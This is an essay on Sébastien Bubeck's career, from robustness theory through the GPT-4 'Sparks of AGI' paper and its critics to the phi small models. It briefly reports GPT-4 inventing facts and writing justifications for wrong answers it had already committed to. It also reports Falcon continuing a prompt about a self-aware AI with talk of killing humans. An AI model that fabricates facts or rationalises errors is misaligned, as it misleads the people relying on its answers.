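# Sébastien Bubeck's path from doubts about large language models to claims of artificial general intelligence

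## Theoretical work and expectations before GPT-4

Sébastien Bubeck (born 1985) is a French-American mathematician who works on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. He taught at Princeton, spent ten years at Microsoft Research and moved in 2024 to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Specialists know him for theorems about decision-making, optimization and neural networks, but he is more widely known for a March 2023 paper in which he and thirteen colleagues reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4. He has said that until he tried GPT-4 in 2022, he had never expected to see a real artificial intelligence in his lifetime.

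GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network. The network is a huge mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by training the network to predict the next word. They give it a stretch of text with the last word missing, the network calculates a likely word, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely next time. David Kestenbaum, who reported on GPT-4 in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 episode of the radio show This American Life, compares this prediction to a phone keyboard offering "late" after someone types "Sorry, I'm gonna be home". To produce a paragraph, the model calculates one word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

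Developers make such models more capable mainly by scaling, which means increasing the parameters, data and computing power. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the month of GPT-4's release, Bubeck gave the example of Google's language models with roughly 8, 60 and 500 billion parameters. The smallest could do a bit of arithmetic, the middle one could also translate, and the largest could explain jokes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. In the same interview, Bubeck defined it as a system that can reason about any topic a person brings up, use tools, and interact with people and with an environment.

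### Bandits and convex optimization

Bubeck grew up in a small town outside Strasbourg and, as he told Microsoft Research (2018) in a podcast, knew nothing about mathematics until he was 18, when he fell in love with it in the first lecture of his preparatory classes. For his doctorate he wanted to do "mathematics of the brain", decided no such thing existed, and settled on machine learning. His CV (Bubeck, 2017) lists a PhD in Lille from 2007 to 2010, a year in Barcelona, an assistant professorship at Princeton from 2011 to 2014, and then Microsoft.

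Bubeck's PhD subject was the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs and has to choose, coin by coin, whether to play the machine that has paid best so far or try another to learn whether it pays more. A website owner has the same problem when choosing an ad for each visitor and seeing only whether that visitor clicks. Mathematicians score a strategy by its regret, meaning how much less it earns over T rounds than the best single machine would have earned. If regret grows like √T, then after 10,000 rounds the gambler is behind by on the order of 100 coins, or a hundredth of a coin per round, and this average loss keeps shrinking as play continues.

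Convex optimization, his other main subject, is the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Such a function has no other dips to get stuck in, so an algorithm can start anywhere, measure the slope and step downhill, a method called gradient descent. Bubeck's best-known early work combines the two subjects. The gambler now has a continuum of machines, the losses form a bowl over them, and each round reveals only the loss at the chosen point. Bubeck and his colleagues first proved that regret can still grow as slowly as √T, but did not find a strategy that achieves this, a result he called both interesting and disappointing. Then, from 2016, he worked out an efficient algorithm with Yin Tat Lee and Ronen Eldan, who both later joined him on the GPT-4 paper.

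The functions minimized in training neural networks are not convex, or bowl-shaped, so the theory of convex optimization does not cover them. Engineers still train networks with gradient descent and a refinement of it, Nesterov's momentum, which was designed for convex functions. Bubeck said in 2018 that "we don't really understand why momentum is working there". Much of his later work addressed the gap between what networks did in practice and what anyone could prove about them.

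### The law of robustness

The part of that work closest to LLMs concerns the size of neural networks. By an old rule of thumb, fitting n data points takes about n parameters. A straight line, for example, has two parameters, slope and height, and can pass through any two points. By the late 2010s, engineers routinely built networks with far more parameters than training examples, and it was not clear why the extra parameters helped.

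Bubeck came to study scale through his work on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change a network's answer from, say, giraffe to gerbil. "We were studying adversarial examples — and then scale imposed itself on us," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022). With Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj, he first stated a conjecture for small networks in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) then proved the general theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*.

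The theorem is about steepness. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. With L = 1, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1; with L = 28, it can move the output by 2.8. A small L therefore rules out the giraffe-to-gerbil jump. Take n training examples, each with an input of d numbers, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels would allow an honest predictor to do, then, up to constants and logarithms,

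L ≥ √(nd/p).

For L to stay near 1, p has to be about nd. Fitting the data at all takes about n parameters, and fitting it smoothly takes d times as many.

The result depends on three conditions. First, a small change in the parameters must change the function only a little, and the parameters must not be astronomically large. Second, the labels must contain some real randomness, since otherwise a small, smooth function might be perfectly accurate and the result would fail. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value at nearly all points. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres.

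The proof is short and relies on isoperimetry. It starts with one function, chosen before seeing the data, and random labels of +1 or −1. A smooth function barely varies across the space, so either the region where it is near +1 or the region where it is near −1 must have probability below about exp(−d/L²). The chance that this function matches all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging that inequality gives the law.

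Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. With n equal to 60,000 and d equal to 784, nd is about 47 million. With one parameter per image, the bound on L is √784, or 28. With 47 million parameters, it falls to 1. Halving the bound requires four times as many parameters.

But 47 million is probably too high. The corners of a digit image are usually blank and neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so far fewer than 784 numbers would describe it. If the effective dimension is 15 to 150, nd is between 0.9 and 9 million. Bubeck and Sellke compared this range with experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in which networks trained to resist adversarial changes jumped from about 10% to about 90% accuracy at some 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The prediction comes closer than the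 old rule does, though the jump occurred well below the predicted range. The evidence is weak because the effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten and the experiments measured accuracy on new images under a different notion of "small change". Bubeck and Sellke themselves called the comparison "highly speculative".

They applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, and estimated that a robust network for it would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks trained for that purpose had at most about a billion. They wrote that perhaps robust models did not exist yet simply because nobody had built them large enough. Bubeck published this argument a year before he saw GPT-4.

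The argument was about smoothness, though, and has no bearing on intelligence. To show that their bound is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke use a model that stores every training image with its label and puts a smooth bump around each one. For MNIST, that takes 60,000 × 785 numbers, or 47.1 million. The model is smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but it is a lookup table that returns zero for any image far from the stored ones. Size does not guarantee smoothness either. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites work by Bombari and colleagues on one simple family of networks that stay fragile however many parameters they have. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that robustness "seems like a prerequisite to generalization", meaning doing well on new data, but this was his opinion and the theorem does not establish it.

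The result has lasted as mathematics. Bubeck and Sellke received an Outstanding Paper Award for it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Peter has since extended the law to heavier-tailed data and dependent samples, among other settings. The original conjecture for two-layer networks remained open because it allows parameters of any size. Shmalo proved it up to one logarithmic factor for the most common types of network in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026).

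### What he expected of AI

Bubeck's views on AI in those years are less well documented than his mathematical results. He had promised himself to keep his blog, *I'm a Bandit*, strictly to science, and its archive is nearly all theorems, lecture notes and conference news. His only substantial statement on record from before 2022 comes from the December 2018 podcast. He told Microsoft Research that the AI the media talked about, which would recommend what to cook or help people sleep better, "doesn't exist yet". He said that gradient descent and the image-recognition networks of the time worked very well, but that many other things were out of reach for existing techniques and researchers needed to "develop fundamentally new tools". He also worried that machine learning had a culture built around claims for which he could see no mathematical basis.

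This skepticism was fairly mild. Bubeck gave no dates, called nothing impossible and did not mention language models. He was also explaining why Microsoft should employ a group of theorists, and anyone doing that would stress how much theory remains to be done. The part about new tools has held up least well. GPT-4 did rely on newer network designs, but Bubeck himself described it in 2023 as still a big neural network trained by gradient descent.

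The evidence for Bubeck's stronger doubts all comes from his later recollections. In the March 2023 interview with Microsoft Research, he said that before GPT-4 he had considered AGI an "unachievable dream". He also recalled thinking as a PhD student that machines might beat people at Go by the end of the 2010s, then at multiplayer video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, and might handle language perhaps 20 years after Go, which would be the late 2030s. The details can't be quite right, since he finished his PhD in 2010 and Dota 2 came out in 2013. He was probably reconstructing them from a general expectation of slow progress, and there is no reason to doubt that he held it. When Google DeepMind announced its Go program AlphaGo in January 2016, he wrote on the blog that computer Go was a notoriously difficult problem at which AI had until then done very badly.

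Models before GPT-4 had upset his timetable too. In the same 2023 interview he said that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had already "basically solved language in a way", nearly two decades earlier than he remembered expecting. Minerva, a mathematics model that Google presented in mid-2022, also surprised him. "I fell from my chair," he recalled in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, a 2026 OpenAI podcast. He could give Minerva the coordinates of some points in the plane, and it would give him the line through them, which is school algebra. He told the story to show how far models had come since, and he had some reason to play up the contrast because he worked for a company that sells them. Still, his surprise suggests that he had expected very little from language models in mathematics. He was also following them closely, and by 2022 his group at Microsoft was running small experiments,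 under the name LEGO, on how such networks come to reason.

Bubeck was a skeptic in the sense that he thought general intelligence was out of reach, but he did not really dismiss language models. Two of his colleagues came much closer to doing so, and retellings should not attribute their words to him. Eldan, his co-author on bandit problems, told This American Life that his wife, a psychologist, can bluff through a few minutes of conversation on any topic and once convinced a mathematics professor that she was a mathematician too. He felt sure that language models were doing the same. A better model might last a little longer "until you basically expose that it's just bullshitting". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was uneasy about how much money Microsoft was putting into OpenAI. When he first saw a demonstration of GPT-4, in September 2022, he thought it was "just a correlation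 machine" and could not possibly grasp cause and effect.

Bubeck said half a year later that his first reaction to GPT-4 was that it could not be real intelligence. He objected in principle that its components were too simple to produce intelligence. He also thought the answers to his mathematical puzzles might already be somewhere on the internet, so that the model was only matching patterns. An experiment was unlikely to settle the first objection, but he could check the second by asking for something that nobody would ever have put online.

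## The GPT-4 tests and the claim of "sparks" of general intelligence

Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI and wanted GPT-4 for its search engine Bing, so a limited number of its researchers tried the model in autumn 2022, about six months before the public did. They had an early, text-only version that OpenAI was still developing. They signed non-disclosure agreements and could discuss the model only with others who had access. According to This American Life, a small group began meeting every Friday to compare what they had seen.

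### New tasks instead of benchmarks

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that this no longer worked because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. If the data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as benchmark contamination, a high score might only mean that the model had memorized the answers. Google had hidden an identifying code in BIG-bench, its large collection of test tasks, to guard against this. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, so Bubeck concluded that all of BIG-bench was in its training data. The code shows only that some of the material was, but that is enough to make the test unreliable.

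The benchmarks were also too easy for GPT-4, and exams written for people didn't test whether it had abilities that people take for granted. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice site. But an interviewer assumes that a candidate will remember tomorrow what she did today, and GPT-4 would not.

The group tried to think of requests that nobody had made before, but did not always succeed. An early request was for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. According to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2023, Bubeck recalled thinking, "What is going on?" But Euclid's proof is in many textbooks, so GPT-4 only had to put a familiar argument into verse.

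### The unicorn

Bubeck's turning point came one night when he got out of bed to ask GPT-4 for a drawing of a unicorn, an animal his three-year-old daughter loved. The model could only produce text, so he asked for the drawing in TikZ, a language for describing figures in mathematical papers. A TikZ program lists instructions, such as drawing an ellipse of a certain size at certain coordinates. GPT-4 wrote the code, and Bubeck ran it and got a crude pink unicorn. It had an oval body, four rectangles for legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, another oval for the head and a tiny yellow triangle on top.

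Bubeck chose TikZ to rule out copying, reasoning that hardly anyone would bother to draw a unicorn in a mathematical language. He said further checks confirmed that there was none online. But his colleague Ece Kamar was sure that a pink unicorn existed somewhere and that GPT-4 had memorized it.

The group answered her by changing the drawing. They took GPT-4's code, deleted the lines for the horn and turned the figure to face the other way. Then they opened a new session, without the original code in its context, pasted in the altered version and said that this unicorn needed a horn. A model that had memorized one finished drawing would probably put the horn back at the old coordinates, which were now in the wrong place, but GPT-4 put it on the head.

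This is good evidence against wholesale copying, because to place the horn, GPT-4 had to work out from numbers which shape was the head and where its top was. It is weaker evidence for Bubeck's conclusion that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn". The request already specified what the code drew and what was missing, and GPT-4 may have learned from many other figures how heads sit on bodies. That would be real generalization, which is more than looking up a picture but less than having the concept of a unicorn.

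Bubeck's earlier work on adversarial examples gave him a particular reason to be impressed by GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn. Researchers had taken such examples as a sign that image-recognition networks never grasped what a cat is. GPT-4 had assembled the unicorn from its parts, which looked to him like evidence of the kind of concept those networks lacked. But one good drawing does not show that a model is free of this fragility, which only appears when someone varies the question.

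Two other tests got much attention. In one, the models had to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The older ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, with the laptop, the bottle and the nail on top. In the other test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would still expect to find the cat in the basket. Psychologists have long used such false-belief puzzles with children, so GPT-4 may have relied more on similar text from its training here than it did when drawing the unicorn. Bubeck nevertheless said in the interview that he could not distinguish GPT-4's grasp of other minds from an adult's, based partly on advice it had given him about an argument with his wife.

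### What the paper claimed

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4* appeared in March 2023 and ran to more than 150 pages. Its abstract included the claim that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who attacked the paper the day after it came out, picked out a bolder sentence from it, that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". Bubeck went further in a tweet, writing "time to face it, the sparks of #AGI have been ignited." The linguist Emily Bender read the tweet aloud in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute.

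"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. The statement describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The paper defined AGI as a system with these abilities at the human level, the news site The Decoder reported. GPT-4 plainly lacked two of the abilities, planning and learning from experience, and the paper acknowledged both gaps.

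Bubeck's favorite illustration of the planning problem was a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588, in which the model had to change one digit to reach a new total, say 595. A person tries out the digits and finds that changing the 3 to a 4 adds the missing 7. GPT-4 would name a digit more or less at random because it had to write its choice before calculating anything. The wrong choice then became part of the text it was continuing, and it generated a justification for it.

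GPT-4 made arithmetic mistakes for the same reason. It did much better on problems like 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 when asked to write out every intermediate step first. Its accuracy then reached 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. GPT-4 also invented facts, such as a McDonald's at gate C2 of the Seattle airport.

In the interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck agreed with the host that GPT-4 was only "lowercase" AGI, because it had no memory between sessions and could not learn anything lasting from its users. Someone who explained a new programming tool to it one day would have to explain it again the next. He thought it would qualify as uppercase AGI if it had memory and could learn. He did not think AGI required a body, and he thought it was a mistake to demand that an intelligent system cope with every environment or act optimally, since people do neither.

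Bubeck also had a hypothesis about where the intelligence he saw in GPT-4 came from. A neural network trained to sort photographs learns to detect edges in its first layers, without being told to, because edges are part of the structure of images. Bubeck suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on such a large and varied body of text that "the only latent structure that unifies all of this data is intelligence". He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and expected researchers to spend years finding out whether it was true.

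His best evidence came from the small LEGO experiments. One network was trained only on systems of linear equations, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, the number in its training data, but failed at four. The second could solve systems with four and five. This suggests that varied data can lead a network to learn more general methods. It does not show that those methods amount to intelligence, and a network might also predict varied text well by using many partial rules that work only on familiar material.

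### Objections

Outsiders could not repeat the work, because the group had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Marcus added that nobody could judge the claim without the training data, since nobody could tell which tasks were new. The altered unicorn test partly addresses this, because the group designed it for cases where the training data are unknown, and anyone could try similar requests on the public model. But a failure there would have proved little, since the group could say that the version it tested was stronger. The objection holds for the exact results but matters less for the general abilities, since later public models have shown far greater ones.

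Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that the paper was an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He noted that the authors themselves called their approach subjective and informal. Bubeck argued in defense that fixed tests cannot measure creativity or conversation. If a model writes a film review unlike the human ones in a benchmark, it may be worse or better than them. That is a fair point about scoring, but the group could still have repeated an open-ended task many times and counted the successes, much as it did with arithmetic. A single success shows that a model can sometimes do something, and Kamar conceded that GPT-4's behavior was "not always consistent".

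Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, put Bubeck in charge of one of several new research groups devoted to the paper's theme. He and Peter Lee said they chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture the imagination of other researchers. It counts in the paper's favor that Lee and Ronen Eldan had started out as skeptics and that it has a whole section on GPT-4's failures. Microsoft's financial interest does not make the results false, but it does make it important that people without such an interest can check them, and they could not.

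The definition of intelligence in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also drew criticism. Bender traced the citation to a 1997 reprint of an editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, first published in the Wall Street Journal in 1994. The editorial defended intelligence research in the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. Its signatories stated that IQ tests were not biased against Black Americans and that average scores differed between racial groups. Bender and Hanna called this plain racism. The borrowed sentence contains nothing about race, and a similar list of abilities could have come from a less disputed source, so the objection is stronger against the choice of source than against the paper's argument.

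Bender's other, more fundamental objection was that the tests lacked construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam is meant to test whether a person knows what a lawyer needs to know, and nobody had shown that a pass means the same for a language model. Bubeck had made nearly the same point about job interviews, but he did not apply it to his own puzzles, which also rely on what a right answer would tell us about a person.

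Later attempts to define AGI have not settled the argument. *A Definition of AGI* proposes a way to measure how close a system comes to human cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, according to *A bad definition of AGI*, an essay that faults the framework for drawing its boundaries from theories of the human mind. GPT-4's low score fits the word "incomplete" in the abstract better than the tweet. In a Nature commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that, by reasonable standards, machines already have general intelligence.

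### Embers of autoregression

The most useful reply to the paper was an experimental study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In it, McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that tests made for people mostly reveal what models have in common with people. To find weaknesses peculiar to LLMs, they started from the task the models were trained on, next-word prediction (also called autoregression). They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

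The reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

In a simple cipher, only one message fits a given string of letters. The first factor is zero for every other message, so how common a message is should not matter. But a neural network only approximates these probabilities, so it gives wrong messages a small probability and can output one that is common enough.

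McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including sorting, counting, forming acronyms and decoding ciphers. They used 100 sentences from a news site as likely text. For a less likely set, they swapped in odd but grammatical words, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences. On a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 had 51% accuracy when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. On reversing a list of words, it had 97% and 53%.

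GPT-4 also failed on some rare versions of common tasks. Shifting letters by 13 places is a common way to hide spoilers online, while shifting them by 12 is rare but no harder. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters were shifted by 13, but when they were shifted by 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

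The *Sparks* paper reports a similar case, in which GPT-4 received programming functions that worked in reverse and used them as though they worked normally. Bubeck said in the interview that GPT-4 could use an invented tool from a description alone. It was evidently less reliable at this when the tool resembled a familiar one.

These results make one success weaker evidence of a general ability. A person who decodes one message has probably understood the rule and can decode the next. That inference was unsafe for GPT-4, and the same doubt applies to its unicorn drawing and its answer about stacking eggs. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of the tasks were harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs were incapable of them. They used plain requests without step-by-step instructions, and they credited *Sparks* with having discussed the limits of next-word prediction.

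A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the study on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning an LLM further trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It did much better than the earlier models. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, and did about as well on the odd linear rule as on the temperature conversion. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made the problems harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with *i*. Even when it was equally accurate on both versions of a task, o1 sometimes needed far more text to solve the rare one.

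Later models have overcome many of GPT-4's failures. Reasoning models can try out several digits before choosing one, and can notice and correct their mistakes. Bubeck partly anticipated this in 2023, when he guessed that next-word prediction might be good enough for training but that systems would need something more when generating answers, so that they could plan and revisit mistakes. But o1 also needed a new kind of training. Chatbots can now carry notes from one conversation to the next, which addresses part of his complaint about memory, but this is not the lasting learning he had in mind. The figures for o1 date from September 2024, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in the much better models of 2026.

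### The debate with Bender

On March 25, 2025, Bubeck, by then working for OpenAI, publicly debated Bender at the Computer History Museum in California on whether LLMs really understand or only mimic their training data. The museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) recounts Bender's argument that LLMs learn only the form of words, while human understanding also draws on context and on cues from the speaker. She argued that a chatbot's text makes sense because its readers interpret it. She said that claiming LLMs do more than this was extraordinary and would require extraordinary evidence, including open training data.

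Bubeck did not meet that demand. "Understanding is in the eye of the beholder," he said. In his view, benchmarks could show progress, but a person could judge how deep it went only by talking with a system and probing it. He suggested asking whether the chatbot had helped you understand something, rather than whether it understood anything itself. He ended by saying that LLMs were both parrot and spark, and that the balance was shifting.

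This position is more cautious than his 2023 claim that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn is. It is also harder to test, because a textbook can help a reader understand too. However, he did not retract the earlier claim. He also still held, as he always had, that the model's intelligence was unlike a human's, and at the museum he said this was why he disliked the term "AI".

### What he has said about danger

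In March 2023 Bubeck said that his first reaction to GPT-4 was excitement, but that worry followed within days. Progress had been much faster than he had expected, and he said, "I do worry where is this going". If the acceleration continued, he said, it would "challenge a lot of things for us as human beings". His most specific concern was about letting models run their own experiments in simulators, a step he thought necessary for discovering new facts. If those experiments included running code or using the internet, he said, it was not hard to imagine what could go wrong. He also warned that GPT-4 made up too much to be safe for critical work. The paper has a section on misinformation, bias and jobs.

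He gave no probability of a catastrophe in that interview and did not call for a slowdown. But the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of giant models cited the *Sparks* paper as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. Someone could accept the paper's claim about what GPT-4 could do and think the danger small, or reject it and still fear a system that people trust too much.

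At the 2025 debate, the moderator asked whether it was dangerous to let people believe there was a mind behind a chatbot. Bender said it plainly was. Bubeck agreed that treating chatbots as human was "not great" and said the field needed better vocabulary. He advised people to decide for themselves when to use the tools, and said he was excited about the next three years. These remarks were milder than the worry he expressed in 2023, but the question was about anthropomorphism, not where AI was heading, so they don't show that he had changed his mind about the larger risks.

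## The Phi models and the move to OpenAI

In the March 2023 interview, Bubeck also proposed a way to study where GPT-4's abilities came from, which he called the "physics of AI". He wanted to explain emergence, the appearance of new abilities as a network and its training data grow. He told Microsoft Research that nobody could work out the phases of water by staring at a waterfall that flows in summer and freezes in winter, so physicists study pure water in a laboratory instead. He compared GPT-4 to the waterfall and proposed that researchers run small experiments with data they fully controlled.

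They should also build toy mathematical models and check their predictions against real networks. His group had already done this for threshold units, which output zero when their input is too small. He considered these units the most basic element of reasoning, and the group linked their emergence to instability in training, which engineers usually try to remove.

### LEGO

Bubeck's example of a controlled experiment was LEGO, though the actual experiment was simpler than the one with equations and Wikipedia that he described in the interview. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, a paper Bubeck co-wrote, gave networks chains of assignments in scrambled order, such as

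b = −a; d = −c; c = +b; a = +1.

The network had to output the value of every variable. Here a is +1, so b is −1, c is −1 and d is +1. In the main test the chains had 12 variables, but the researchers supplied correct answers only for the first six during training. They then checked whether the network could work out the other six.

They compared two copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One started with random parameters, and the other had been trained on ordinary text before it was trained on the puzzles. Bubeck's account implied that the text and puzzles were mixed together. The random copy did only slightly better than guessing on the seventh variable. The pretrained copy solved variables much further down the chain, with far less training.

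Bubeck was right that pretraining helped, but the researchers' explanation was more modest than his. He said that varied data had forced the network to find "unifying principles" and components of intelligence. The researchers pointed to BERT's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which other words to draw on when processing each word. In the pretrained copy, some heads already linked each symbol to its other occurrences, and others linked neighboring symbols. Solving a chain requires both kinds. The first connects the a in "a = +1" with the a in "b = −a", and the second carries the value across the equals sign. When the researchers set up these two patterns in a fresh network, using random data instead of real text, it gained much of the same advantage. They concluded that pretraining might help by giving the network a better starting point, not complex knowledge. LEGO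 is therefore weak support for Bubeck's idea that GPT-4 became intelligent because its training text was so varied.

The paper from Bubeck's group also showed, nine months before the "sparks" paper, that a right answer on a test can reveal little about the method behind it. Networks that started from random parameters often solved the last variable in a chain before most of the others, perhaps by counting minus signs. An even number of them means the last variable is +1, so a network can get it right without following the chain. When training encouraged this shortcut, the networks did worse on the variables in between.

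Other researchers still use the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) uses it to prove mathematical results about how networks learn to reason, and *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses it in experiments where networks learn tasks one after another.

### TinyStories

LEGO puzzles are very different from language, which two of Bubeck's co-authors on the GPT-4 paper studied next. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked why models with about 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few coherent words. English might be too hard for a small network, or the web might cover too many subjects for the network to learn the basics.

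To find out, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. The main difficulty was that the models kept writing much the same story. Eldan and Li therefore required each story to use a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from a list of about 1,500 words. One such set was "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient". They also added random requirements, such as a bad ending.

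Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent, consistent stories from this material. In one test, models continued a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the version from a model with 28 million parameters, the soup is very bitter, and Tom apologizes and finds her some bread and cheese. In the version from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Tom tells her, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter."

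GPT-2 XL had learned from the web, so nursery stories suited the small model much better. But the experiment shows that the model size at which an ability emerges depends on the data. This finding contributed to the "physics of AI" and raised the question of whether the same method would work for something more useful.

### phi-1

Two years after proving that fitting data smoothly takes many parameters, Bubeck was asking how few a capable model needs. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang et al., 2023), which he co-wrote with Eldan, Li and others, applied the idea to Python programming. They argued that most online code is poor material for learning to program, because much of it only configures settings or depends on other files, and the interesting parts are often poorly explained.

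They started with 35 million files and samples of public code, totaling about 35 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of these for their educational value to a beginner. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and used it to filter the collection down to about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, on varied topics and for varied readers to avoid repetition. It also wrote about 880,000 short exercises with solutions.

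The model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters. Training on the filtered code and textbooks took under four days on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors and covered the data about eight times, or some 50 billion tokens in all. Fine-tuning, a second and shorter round of training, used only the exercises and took another seven hours. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, accuracy was 29% before fine-tuning and 50.6% after it. Gunasekar and colleagues compared this with published scores for other models:

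| Model | Parameters | Size of training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion tokens | 50.6% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 33.6% |
| WizardCoder | 16 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 57.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | not given | 47% |
| PaLM-Coder | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 | not given | not given | 67% |

Fine-tuning also helped with tasks that the exercises did not cover, such as writing simple games with the Pygame library. But phi-1 worked only in Python, could use few of the less common libraries and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes. Microsoft released the model but, for proprietary reasons, withheld some details of how the company had generated the data.

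### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

The later models extended the recipe from code to general text, and the mixture changed each time:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | Added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on common sense and general knowledge, based on 20,000 topics |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | Added more synthetic text and web pages filtered for quality |
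| phi-3 | April 2024 | 3.8 to 14 billion | Mostly filtered web text at first, then mostly synthetic text |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% web pages, 20% code, 10% books, papers and similar sources |

The clearest evidence that synthetic data helps comes from phi-1.5. For *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained another model of the same size on filtered web data alone. That model scored below 3% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, while phi-1.5 scored 40% by writing code to calculate the answers. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 15%. A version of phi-1.5 trained on both synthetic and filtered web data did best, at 45%.

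Li and colleagues also hoped that leaving out web text would make the model less toxic. They wrote 86 provocative prompts and graded the answers themselves. phi-1.5 failed on 34, which is still a lot but fewer than the 54 for Llama 2 and the 50 for Falcon, another model of about 7 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the first thing a newly self-aware AI would do. Falcon's continuation was about killing humans, while phi-1.5's was a short lecture on understanding other minds.

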